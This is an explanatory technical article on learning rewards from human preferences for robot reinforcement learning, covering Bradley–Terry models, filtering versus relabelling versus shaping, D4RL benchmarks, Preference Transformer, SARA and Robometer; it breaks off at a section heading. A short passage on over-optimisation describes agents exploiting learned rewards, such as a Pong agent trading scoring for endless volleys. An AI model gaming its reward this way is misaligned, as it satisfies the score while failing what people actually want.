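# Using rewards learned from human preferences to filter offline trajectories and shape online reinforcement learning

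## What a learned preference reward is and where it is used

A learned preference reward is a numerical score for behaviour, produced by a model trained on human judgements of which behaviour is better. It replaces or supplements the reward that a programmer would otherwise write by hand in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Researchers call the technique preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name made familiar by language models. Once trained, the model can score any recording of behaviour, whatever produced it, so people can use it on a store of old recordings before the agent's training starts or on the agent's new behaviour as it learns.

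### A robot arm that moves the wrong way

Take a robot arm that has to touch a target. At each step the arm is in some state (the angles and speeds of its joints, the position of the target) and takes an action (the torques of its motors). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses the next action. The sequence of states and actions from one attempt is a trajectory, and a piece of a trajectory is a segment. Each step also earns a reward, for instance 1 while the fingertip touches the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

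return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, so maximising the discounted return favours policies that reach rewards sooner.

The arm may reach the target every time but by a route its owner dislikes. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) simulated such a case in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, where the owner wanted only counter-clockwise movement, perhaps because something stood in the way on the other side. An arm trained on the task reward alone took the shortest path to a hard target, which was clockwise. The training had worked, but the task reward had no term for direction.

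The owner can retrain the arm online or offline. In online reinforcement learning, the arm acts, collects reward, updates its policy and acts again, which takes many attempts and can damage a real machine. Offline reinforcement learning uses an offline dataset, which is a fixed set of trajectories. These may come from human operators, old controllers or half-trained policies. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the recorded actions. Cloning needs no reward, but it copies the bad attempts along with the good ones.

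Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards and can assemble behaviour that no single trajectory contains. If one recording runs from A to B and another from B to C, the algorithm can join them into a route from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. However, a policy may come to favour actions that the dataset does not cover, and the algorithm cannot try them. Ordinary algorithms can fail badly in this setting, and their value estimates can diverge even on expert data, so many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

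### Why people compare behaviours instead of writing a reward

Most goals are harder to write as a formula than a penalty for clockwise movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrations are an alternative, but a person may be unable to demonstrate the movements of a machine with many joints and a nonhuman body, and would find it much easier to recognise good behaviour.

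Christiano and colleagues also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. To test whether comparisons also make better training data, they fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage.

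Learning rewards from preferences predates 2017. Riad Akrour and colleagues had learned rewards from preferences over whole trajectories, in small problems with hand-coded features, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues had used comparisons of short segments, though with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up. In their system, the policy trains on the current learned reward while a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The curves with real human labels come from single runs, so this near-match is only a rough indication. Results on Atari, with 5,500 human comparisons, were more mixed. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and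 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no reward function.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r̂ be a neural network that outputs a number for each state and action, and let R(A) be the sum of those numbers over segment A. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

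P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Chess rating systems likewise convert the difference between two players' ratings into the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose segment A, in which the arm turns counter-clockwise, has a summed reward of 3.2, and segment B, in which it turns clockwise, has 1.7. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

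Training adjusts the network so that such predictions fit the labels. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)],

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The weight μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B; a tie gives each segment a weight of one half. If the owner picks A in the example, the pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If she picks B it adds 1.70, and training will then push the reward of B's steps up and that of A's steps down. Nobody labels a single step. The network has to work out which steps deserve credit from the way they recur across many preferred and rejected segments.

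The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change any prediction, provided that the segments are equally long. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before training on it. The scale also has no natural relation to the units of a task reward, which is a practical problem when the two are added together.

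The formula also assumes that labellers make mistakes at random and less often as the difference in reward grows, whereas real labellers sometimes slip on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which lowers the 0.82 of the example to 0.79 and means that no prediction can exceed 0.95. This allowance does not cover systematic bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, uses the same formula without modelling the labeller's irrationality and warns that this could lead to poor inference. The formula also implies that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C), but Rajaram and colleagues cite psychological research against that. Their method replaces the pairwise formula with a set-based encoder, which scores a trajectory by its similarity to the preferred trajectories as a group.

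### Filtering, relabelling and shaping

Suppose the arm's owner has 1,000 recorded attempts. She compares a few hundred pairs of segments and fits a reward model. Her next step depends on how she will use the model.

**Filtering.** The model scores all 1,000 attempts, she keeps the best 100, and behaviour cloning trains a policy on those. Researchers who have the true reward have long filtered by return in the same way. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a software library for such datasets, stores each episode's total reward partly so that users can select the top 10% efficiently. Discarding data can hurt performance, though. In the paper's tests on human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, cloning scored 56.9 with all the data and 17.5 with the best tenth. This case is extreme because the dataset has only 25 demonstrations, so the best tenth is two or three.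 On many other datasets, the two scores were about equal. Filtering by a learned score also introduces that score's errors. Rajaram and colleagues propose filtering with their score but leave the imitation experiment to future work.

**Relabelling** is the main alternative to filtering. The owner keeps all 1,000 attempts, uses the learned model to assign a reward to every step, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the whole dataset. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a loop that draws pairs of segments from the dataset, asks a person to compare the pair whose label would be most informative, retrains the reward model, and repeats. The model relabels the data only after the last question. The argument for keeping bad attempts is that part of a failed attempt may be good. In one of the paper's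 experiments, the dataset contained only trips between random points in a maze, yet the trained policy circled the maze counter-clockwise, as the labeller wanted. No recording contained a complete circle, so a filter on whole trajectories could not have selected one.

**Shaping.** Here the arm learns online, and the learned reward becomes an extra term:

total reward = task reward + λ × learned reward,

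where λ sets how much the preference counts. Rajaram and colleagues treated their arm in this way. The preferred examples all showed counter-clockwise movement towards an easy, large target. With the learned reward added, the arm also went counter-clockwise to the hard, small one, even though that route earned less task reward. They describe this as a toy experiment, and it is one, but it shows what shaping is for: the owner accepts a lower task reward in exchange for movement she likes.

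### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation is training that raises the learned reward while performance on the true objective, what the labellers want, levels off or falls. It happens because the learned reward is estimated from limited data, so a search for the highest scores also finds behaviour to which the reward model gives too high a score.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training in Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical volleys. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the risk of such failures as one reason to train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

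Filtering, relabelling and shaping are all exposed to errors in the learned reward. A filter can keep the wrong trajectories, but it can only choose from recorded ones. With relabelling, the offline policy is optimized towards whatever the model scores highly, though it is constrained to stay close to the data. With shaping, the agent can reach states unlike any the labellers judged, and it will keep returning to them as long as the model scores them highly. These mechanisms alone suggest that filtering is the safest use and shaping the most exposed, but experiments are needed to measure how large the differences are.

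### The D4RL datasets

Most offline experiments in this field use D4RL, the collection that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task consists of a fixed dataset and a simulator in which researchers test the finished policy. The simulator's own reward usually stands in for the true objective. The datasets that matter most here are these:

| Dataset | Origin of the data | Steps |
|---|---|---|
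| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d: random | An untrained policy | 1 million |
| The same robots: medium | A partly trained policy | 1 million |
| The same robots: medium-replay | Everything recorded in training up to the medium level | About 100,000 to 200,000 |
| The same robots: medium-expert | Equal parts expert and weaker data | 2 million |
| Adroit: human | 25 human demonstrations per task with a simulated 24-joint hand | 5,000 to about 11,000 |
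| Franka Kitchen: complete, partial, mixed | Human demonstrations with a simulated arm | 3,680 (complete); 136,950 (each of the others) |
| Maze2D | A planner steering a ball to random goals | 1 to 4 million |

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simple simulated bodies whose task is to move forward. The kitchen and maze data test stitching. According to Fu and colleagues, some trajectories in the "partial" kitchen data solve the whole task, while none in the "mixed" data do. Younis and colleagues reverse the two descriptions.

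Scores run roughly from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A D4RL score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert, though a policy can exceed 100. Younis and colleagues report that D4RL remains the default benchmark in 2026, although the original data depend on software that is no longer maintained. They regenerated the tasks on current software, but the new data differ from the old, so scores on the two versions are not exactly comparable.

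D4RL contains no preference labels. Rajaram and colleagues took theirs from two groups, one led by Changyeon Kim and the other by Gaon An, who had asked people to compare 100-step segments. Hopper medium-expert has 100 labelled pairs, which cover at most 20,000 of its two million steps, so the learned reward is an extrapolation for at least 99% of the data.

A more serious weakness is that a policy can do well on some of these datasets without a useful reward. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average, and trained policies as before. On Hopper medium-replay, the return was 1,046 with the true reward, 1,127 with the average and 955 with zero. The reward hardly mattered because the offline algorithm, a common one, stayed so close to copying the data. On the medium maze, the same replacements cut the return from 135 to between 30 and 35.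 Good results on Hopper may therefore be weak evidence that a learned reward is useful. The maze is a better test because it is hard to do well there without a useful reward.

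## How preferences become a score for a trajectory

The reward model in the arm example gives each step a number that depends only on the current state and action, and it scores a segment by adding those numbers. Both choices are convenient, but they poorly match how a person judges a clip. Someone who sees the arm hit an obstacle in the first second will judge the rest of the clip with that collision in mind, and a single striking moment can decide the comparison. Later methods have changed how the steps combine, separated the paired segments, and in one case eliminated human comparisons.

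### A weighted sum over the whole clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the pairwise comparison but replaced the plain sum with

score(A) = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H,

where H is the number of steps in segment A. The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything that has happened up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the entire segment. The logistic formula and the loss stay the same. If r̂ₜ depended only on the current step and every weight were 1, this would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model again.

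A transformer, the type of network behind language models, computes both parts. Its layers use attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from other positions. A causal transformer, in which step t can draw only on steps 1 to t, first takes the states and actions and outputs one vector per step. A further attention layer turns each vector into a query vector, a key vector and a single number, r̂ₜ. For each step i, the layer takes the inner product of that step's query with every key, then applies a softmax to make the results positive and sum to 1. The resulting values measure how much step i attends to each step, and averaging them over all i gives the weights. This layer isn't causal, so a later event can change the weight of an earlier step.

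Since the weights sum to 1, the score is a weighted average. Suppose a four-step segment has rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1. With equal weights, it scores 0.6. If the attention layer puts a weight of 0.7 on the third step and 0.1 on each of the others, the segment scores 1.44, and the third step determines the outcome of most comparisons that include the segment.

The policy is trained on the learned rewards without the weights. Kim and colleagues feed the most recent H steps to the network and use r̂ₜ for the latest step as the reward. The policy therefore maximises a discounted sum of the r̂ₜ, whereas the network is fitted to human choices using the weighted sum. If a kind of step always has a tiny weight, its reward hardly affects that fit, so the labels barely constrain the reward, yet the policy receives it in full.

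To test the design, Kim and colleagues fitted three reward models to the same human labels: the ordinary one, one with an LSTM (an older kind of memory network), and the Preference Transformer. They relabelled the D4RL data with each model and trained policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm. IQL estimates the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones, then copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimates. On four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, the average scores were 62.4 for the ordinary model, 71.0 for the LSTM and 83.7 for the Preference Transformer, compared with 84.4 for the true reward.

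Most of that improvement comes from a single dataset. On Hopper medium-replay the ordinary model scored 11.6 and the Preference Transformer 84.5, while on the two Walker2d datasets they were about equal. On simulated robot-arm tasks the average score rose only from 72.8 to 74.7. The Hopper result qualifies the earlier finding of Shin and colleagues that removing the reward lowered performance little on this dataset. A bad learned reward can evidently harm performance there more than having no reward.

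The largest relative gain was in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and the score was 49.4, against 20.2 for the ordinary model. However, Gaon An and colleagues later found a bug in how AntMaze sets its goals. After they fixed it, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even with the true reward, and Rajaram and colleagues left AntMaze out of their experiments for this reason. There is therefore good evidence for the weighted sum on Hopper, but little elsewhere.

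### Similarity to a preferred set

The Preference Transformer still learns from one pair at a time, so a wrong label teaches it something false about two particular clips. Rajaram and colleagues designed their method, Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), around this problem. They cite realistic error rates between 5% and 38%, and an observed disagreement rate of 25% among labellers. SARA treats the labels as evidence about two groups of clips, in these steps:

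1. Split every labelled pair. Put the preferred segment in one set and the other segment in a second, non-preferred set. If the labeller called a tie, put both segments in both sets.
2. Encode each segment. A transformer reads its states and actions, with their positions in time, and averages over the steps to give one vector per segment.
3. Divide each set at random into k subsets. A second transformer reads the vectors in a subset, in no particular order, and outputs a single vector of 16 numbers for the subset. All the main experiments use k = 2, and the division changes with every pass through the data.
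4. Train both transformers so that subsets of the same kind get similar vectors and subsets of different kinds get dissimilar ones.
5. Freeze the transformers and pass the whole preferred set through them. The result is the preference representation, a fixed vector z*.
6. To score a trajectory at time t, encode everything up to t as a vector zₜ and measure how closely it points in the direction of z*.

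The loss in step 4 is SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues developed for images in 2020. With k = 2 there are two preferred vectors, p₁ and p₂, and two non-preferred ones, n₁ and n₂. The loss for p₁ is

−log [ exp(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) / ( exp(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) + exp(cos(p₁, n₁)/τ) + exp(cos(p₁, n₂)/τ) ) ],

and each of the other three vectors has a term of the same form. Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences. If p₁ has a similarity of 0.5 with its partner and of 0.4 and 0.3 with the non-preferred vectors, the loss is about 0.41. If training moves these values to 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, the loss falls to about 0.0004, and little pressure to change anything remains.

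The reward itself is just

rₜ = cos(zₜ, z*).

In the arm example, a trajectory that has so far turned counter-clockwise should earn close to 1 per step, and a clockwise one much less. This score has a fixed range, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward. Rajaram and colleagues first used the more general form α cos(zₜ, z*) − β cos(zₜ, n*), where n* represents the non-preferred set, but the weights made little difference on Hopper medium-replay. The policy scored 84.7 with the preferred vector alone and 83.9 with the non-preferred vector alone. Presumably training had pushed the two vectors so far apart that distance from one was nearly the same as closeness to the other.

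SARA doesn't need pairs, and its preferred and non-preferred sets may differ in size, so an owner can just pick out some recordings she likes. If she does compare pairs, SARA discards some of the information. Suppose she prefers clip 3 to clip 2 and clip 2 to clip 1. A pairwise model can recover the order 3, 2, 1, but SARA puts clip 2 in both sets and doesn't record which clip it was preferred to. The method can still work when pairs are drawn at random, because better clips win more of their comparisons and are more likely to land in the preferred set. With only about 100 pairs, however, most clips appear once, and a good clip that was compared with a better one counts as non-preferred.

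### Returns with wrong labels

To measure the effect of mistakes, Rajaram and colleagues flipped some of the human labels at random, at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and left the ties alone. The two medium-replay datasets have 500 labelled pairs each and the other four have 100. Every score is an average over eight runs with different random seeds. SARA had three rivals:

- the Preference Transformer;
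- the Preference Transformer with adaptive denoising, which ignores the labels that fit worst at each training step, up to 30% of them;
- direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO), which trains a policy on predicted preferences without a reward model.

All the methods except DPPO supplied rewards to IQL. Each arrow in the table below points from the D4RL score with the original labels to the score with 20% of them flipped.

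| Dataset | True reward | Preference Transformer | With denoising | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 92.3 | 74.5 → 49.8 | 80.2 → 62.9 | 69.0 → 68.7 | 84.7 → 82.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 80.8 | 89.6 → 68.1 | 71.3 → 79.0 | 108.1 → 28.9 | 80.5 → 85.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 77.5 | 74.4 → 71.7 | 75.7 → 74.4 | 47.2 → 41.0 | 78.2 → 76.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.6 | 109.7 → 109.4 | 110.0 → 109.5 | 108.7 → 108.8 | 108.4 → 108.4 |
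| Kitchen partial | 44.9 | 59.5 → 58.6 | 61.7 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 38.4 | 64.8 → 64.2 |
| Kitchen mixed | 54.0 | 53.3 → 44.7 | 53.5 → 41.6 | 43.6 → 46.1 | 50.5 → 49.0 |

Hopper medium-replay is SARA's best case. With a fifth of the labels flipped, SARA's score fell by less than two points, while the Preference Transformer's fell by 25. SARA's scores on the flipped labels also varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.8 compared with 25.7 for the Preference Transformer.

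With the original labels, SARA's results are mixed. On Hopper medium-expert it scored 80.5, far below DPPO's 108.1 and also below the Preference Transformer. It came last on Walker2d medium-expert, though by less than two points, and scored below the Preference Transformer on Kitchen mixed. Across the six datasets, it scored higher than the Preference Transformer on three and lower on three. The argument for using SARA therefore depends on some labels being wrong, and someone with a few hundred careful comparisons has less reason to use it.

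Some of the differences are noise. SARA's score on Hopper medium-expert went up when a fifth of the labels were made wrong, and its standard deviation there with the original labels was 48. Each score also comes from the best point in training, chosen using the simulator's true reward. All the methods get the same benefit, but someone with only preferences couldn't pick that point.

Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA improves on competing methods by a mean of 31% at the 20% error rate. This figure averages 18 ratios, one for each competing method on each dataset. About a third of the improvement comes from a single ratio, on Hopper medium-expert, where DPPO performed so poorly that SARA scored nearly three times as much. The median improvement is about 10%. The mean improvement is 19% against the Preference Transformer alone and 11% against the Preference Transformer with denoising.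 The last comparison is probably the most useful for a practitioner, because denoising is a small change to an existing method.

The significance test for the overall advantage has a similar weakness. It is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 24 cells, one for each combination of six datasets and four error rates (including zero for the original labels). The test ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the wins outweigh the losses by more than expected from chance. It assumes that the differences are independent, but the four cells from one dataset share their recordings, human labels and simulator. For example, SARA scores about one point below the Preference Transformer on Walker2d medium-expert with or without flipped labels, and the test counts this more than once. The same test on only the six datasets at the 20% error rate gives a two-sided p-value of 0.06 against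 each of the three other methods, since SARA wins on five datasets and narrowly loses on the sixth. This result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would provide.

Some of the six datasets are also weaker tests of the reward than others. On Walker2d medium-replay, every method that gave IQL a reward scored between 71 and 79. Rajaram and colleagues also trained SARA's encoder on labels for Hopper, which has one leg, and used it to score the two-legged Walker2d. They copied each of Hopper's joint angles, speeds and torques onto both of the walker's legs. They acknowledge that this is physically unrealistic, because a good walker doesn't move its legs in unison. The resulting policy scored only a few points lower than one based on labels for Walker2d itself. They present this as a successful transfer of preferences, but it may equally mean that any reward for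 staying upright and moving forward is good enough on this dataset.

On Kitchen partial, policies trained on three of the learned rewards scored 14 to 20 points higher than the policy trained on the true reward. A learned reward gives a number at every step, which may make it easier for a policy to learn from, but it can't measure the true objective more accurately than the true reward does.

### Why a set may resist wrong labels

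Wrong labels damage pairwise models, possibly because they produce larger gradients than correct labels when the model already ranks the clips correctly. Let Δ be the model's summed reward for the better clip A minus its summed reward for the worse clip B. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a correct label increases Δ with a gradient of magnitude 1 / (1 + e^Δ), and a wrong label decreases it with a gradient of magnitude 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). At Δ = 3, where the model is already fairly sure that A is better, these magnitudes are about 0.05 and 0.95, so one wrong label offsets about 20 correct ones.

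Neither force can exceed 1, so no single label can push the model arbitrarily far. The imbalance also corrects itself. If a fifth of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the two forces balance where e^Δ = 4, at Δ ≈ 1.4. Below that value, the correct labels exert more total force than the wrong ones. Random mistakes therefore shrink the difference between a good clip and a bad one but don't reverse it. The gradient of SARA's loss with respect to a similarity can reach 1/τ, which is 10, so its loss isn't gentler in this respect. Large gradients are at best part of the explanation.

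The balance holds only if many labels concern the same difference. A flexible network trained on 100 labels can fit each one separately, including the wrong ones, by relying on incidental features of the clips. Rajaram and colleagues cite work by Mohammad Azar and colleagues on this kind of overfitting. The errors then spread to the whole dataset when the network relabels it. The denoising results partly fit this account. Ignoring the worst-fitting labels recovered 13 of the 25 points that the Preference Transformer had lost on Hopper medium-replay, but made the result on Kitchen mixed slightly worse.

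SARA's loss has no term for an individual label. With 100 pairs, no ties and a 20% error rate, each set of 100 segments contains 20 that belong in the other. A random half of either set then contains about ten wrong segments, and usually between six and 14. Because about 80% of the segments in each subset are labelled correctly, the encoder can use the majority pattern to tell preferred subsets from non-preferred ones. Once it has found that pattern, the loss is close to zero, and memorising the exceptions would barely reduce it further. Rajaram and colleagues observed something like this in the encoder's output for Hopper medium-replay, where some segments with low true reward stayed far from the centres of both groups despite their labels.

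If set encoding matters, smaller subsets should do worse. Rajaram and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which each subset is a single segment and there is no set encoding. On Hopper medium-replay, they varied k, the number of subsets per set. The score was 84.7 with two subsets, 85.0 with three and 84.5 with four, but 76.8 with 16, and the standard deviation rose from 3.1 to 18.9. They attribute the drop to subsets approaching a single segment.

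This supports the explanation, though not conclusively. Splitting a set this large into 16 subsets still leaves about 30 segments in each, which is not very far from the 50 or so that SARA uses successfully on the smaller datasets. Changing k also changes how many vectors the loss compares at once, so the size of the subsets may not be the cause. Finally, the comparison used the original labels, so it shows that large subsets help, but not that they help because of wrong labels.

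Random flips are also the easiest kind of error for a method that relies on majorities to handle. If every labeller mistakes speed for good balance, the errors are consistent and become the majority pattern that the encoder picks out, so shuffling the subsets cannot remove them.

### Robometer: comparisons without labellers

For each task, SARA and the Preference Transformer both use new labels to train a new small network that takes joint angles as input. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to score videos of many robots doing many tasks. Robometer takes a written instruction and a video and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed.

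The reward model also learns from comparisons of trajectories, which a program, rather than people, labels using information already in the datasets. For two attempts at the same instruction, the program labels the one with the better outcome as preferred, such as an expert demonstration over a failure. For videos of different tasks, it labels the one that matches the instruction as preferred. It also takes an expert video, plays part of it backwards so that the robot seems to undo its work, and labels the original as preferred.

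Human judgement does enter earlier. People scored partial success in RoboArena, a collection of robot evaluations that supplies about 12,000 of the trajectories, and Liang and colleagues marked by hand where the task ends in ten sample videos from each source. In another source, an AI model produced the success labels, which were so unreliable that a second model had to remove 45% of the trajectories.

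"Preferred" here therefore means closer to completing the instruction, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this subject. The owner of the arm couldn't teach Robometer to favour counter-clockwise movement by choosing between clips of two successful attempts, because its training doesn't use such choices. She would have to specify the direction in the instruction or train the model further on her own examples.

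The training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with videos of people. Each pairing of a video with a description counts as one trajectory, so one attempt filmed by two cameras can count twice. About 140,000 trajectories come from sources that mix successes with failures, and nearly three-quarters of these are simulated. Training used 416,000 comparisons (6,500 steps of 64 each), too few to cover every trajectory.

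**Architecture.** Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a vision-language model (a network already trained on images, video and text) with about four billion parameters. During training it reads the instruction and then two videos, each cut down to eight frames so that it can't use length to judge quality. An extra learned token follows each frame of the first video and can draw only on the instruction and the frames up to that point. Another follows the second video and can draw on the instruction and both videos. Small networks make the predictions from the model's outputs at these tokens.

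**Losses.** The total loss is the plain sum of three parts:

loss = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

L_preference is the cross-entropy for predicting which video better completes the instruction. L_progress trains the model to estimate progress at each frame of the first video. For an expert demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so the model should output 0.5 halfway through. The model predicts a distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1, and its estimate is the mean of that distribution. L_success is the cross-entropy for predicting whether the task is complete at each of these frames.

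The target t/T is easy to compute, but it rests on the crude assumption that experts work at an even pace. Failed attempts have no such target, because the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again, so earlier models of this type made little use of them. A comparison requires knowing only that one attempt went better than another, so Liang and colleagues can use failures, as well as successful recordings that run on for an unknown time after the task is done.

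The score of a single trajectory comes from the progress output, because the preference output needs two videos and so cannot serve directly as a reward. Comparisons improve the reward only by changing the internal representation that both outputs share, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they train the reward directly.

Liang and colleagues tried the tighter link by training a version with a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately and compares the two scores only in the loss. It ranked trajectories much worse than the version that processes both videos together, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.64 on the scale explained below. They attribute this to the model being able to compare the videos frame by frame when it processes them together, whereas separate scores have to be on the same scale across many unrelated tasks. That difficulty hardly arises in the Hopper experiments, where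 all clips show one robot and one task, so the result isn't evidence against pairwise reward models in general.

### How well Robometer ranks trajectories

The main test is whether the final score ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task correctly. Kendall's τ measures this as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties. The test videos come from scenes at three universities that were not in any model's training data.

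Robometer reached 0.64. The next best model, at 0.50, was the four-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, another vision-language model, which rates progress on a five-point scale. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's much smaller dataset of 45,000 trajectories, it reached 0.55. About a third of the lead therefore comes from the training method and the rest from the larger dataset.

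The size of the test set is unclear because Liang and colleagues give it as 976 trajectories in one place and 571 in another. In their breakdown of the 571, over half come from a single laboratory's arm, and four of the six groups contain 36 or fewer. The headline figure gives all six groups equal weight. Weighting them by size lowers Robometer's score to about 0.58 and RoboReward's to about 0.46, so Robometer still leads.

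Ablations separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of the failures. The table includes a second test on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, for which Liang and colleagues trained separate models on a few thousand simulated trajectories.

| Training | Tracks progress in successful videos (correlation) | Ranks attempts, new scenes (τ) | Ranks attempts, LIBERO-90 (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
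| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons added, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Recorded failures added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The first column, for the new scenes, hardly changes. A model trained only on progress tracks a successful attempt almost perfectly, with scores that rise steadily from start to finish, but it is poor at telling a success from a failure. Nothing in its training teaches it to give a low score to a video that looks roughly like the task. Comparisons add that training signal. In the new scenes, most of the improvement appeared before the model was trained on any recorded failures, when the comparisons came only from mismatched instructions and reversed videos. The reversed videos mattered most. Removing them lowered τ from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing the mismatched instructions lowered it to 0.56.

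Robometer's training also carries over to new data. On RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 robot failures and corrections, Robometer had a τ of 0.44 before further training and 0.80 after it. The original Qwen model reached 0.10 after the same further training. The examples were evidently too few to teach the ranking from scratch, but enough to adapt a model that had already learned it.

Results on an outside benchmark are less one-sided. RoboRewardBench, built by RoboReward's developers, measures average error on a five-point scale. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size. The larger, eight-billion-parameter RoboReward model (0.67) and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model (0.69), both did better than Robometer. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's coarse scale and its use of the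 final score alone. They may be right, since GPT-5 mini did badly on their own test when scoring progress frame by frame, but each group's model looks best on the test that group designed.

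## The case for imitating only the trajectories that score well

To filter trajectories, a learned reward only has to score good ones above bad ones. The size of the scores doesn't matter, because doubling every score leaves the same trajectories at the top. The owner of the arm only has to keep the best-scoring trajectories and train a policy to copy them.

The strongest argument for imitating only high-scoring trajectories is that it avoids learning a value function, which estimates the return that will follow from a state or an action. Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms, including IQL, learn one and fit it largely to its own predictions. The target for each step is the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so an overestimate spreads to earlier steps, and offline the algorithm can't correct it by trying the action. IQL limits the damage by using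 only recorded actions, but it still requires fitting several networks and choosing a discount factor and other settings that control how strongly high estimates count. Researchers usually tune these settings with the true reward, which someone with only preferences doesn't have.

Behaviour cloning trains one network with one loss. The loss on held-out recordings measures how accurately the network copies, but not how well the copy performs. Filtering uses the learned reward only once, before training begins. The policy never receives the score, so training does not reward it for behaviour that the reward model overrates. Errors in the score can still put bad recordings into the training set, but the owner can look for them by watching the 100 recordings she is about to use.

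Behaviour cloning trains only on actions that were taken in the recorded states, but the finished policy can still behave in ways that never occurred. It will have to generalise to states that no recording contains. A simple clone may also average conflicting demonstrations, and so hit an obstacle that half the demonstrators passed on the left and half on the right. Filtering the trajectories by score helps if the score favours one side.

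### Scoring, cutting and cloning

With 1,000 recorded attempts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Score every attempt. A reward model gives one number per step, so the owner has to decide how to combine them. A sum can favour length over quality: 200 steps at 0.3 total 60, and 100 steps at 0.5 total only 50. Since the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, sums over recordings of different lengths give an arbitrary ranking. The average per step avoids this, and for a score that estimates progress the final value may be better still.
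2. Choose a cut-off. A top fraction fixes the amount of data and accepts whatever quality that brings. A threshold fixes the quality and may leave almost nothing.
3. Clone the attempts that remain.
4. Train two more clones, one on all the data and one on a random selection as large as the filtered set, and compare all three on the true objective. The random selection separates the effect of the score from the effect of having less data. The clone of everything shows whether discarding was worth it.

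In symbols, step 3 minimises

loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, i runs over attempts and t over their steps. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a kept attempt and 0 for a discarded one. IQL ends with a similar sum, but its weights apply to single steps and come from the value function. The filter is the cruder of the two, since one number decides the fate of a whole recording.

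### What the cut-off trades

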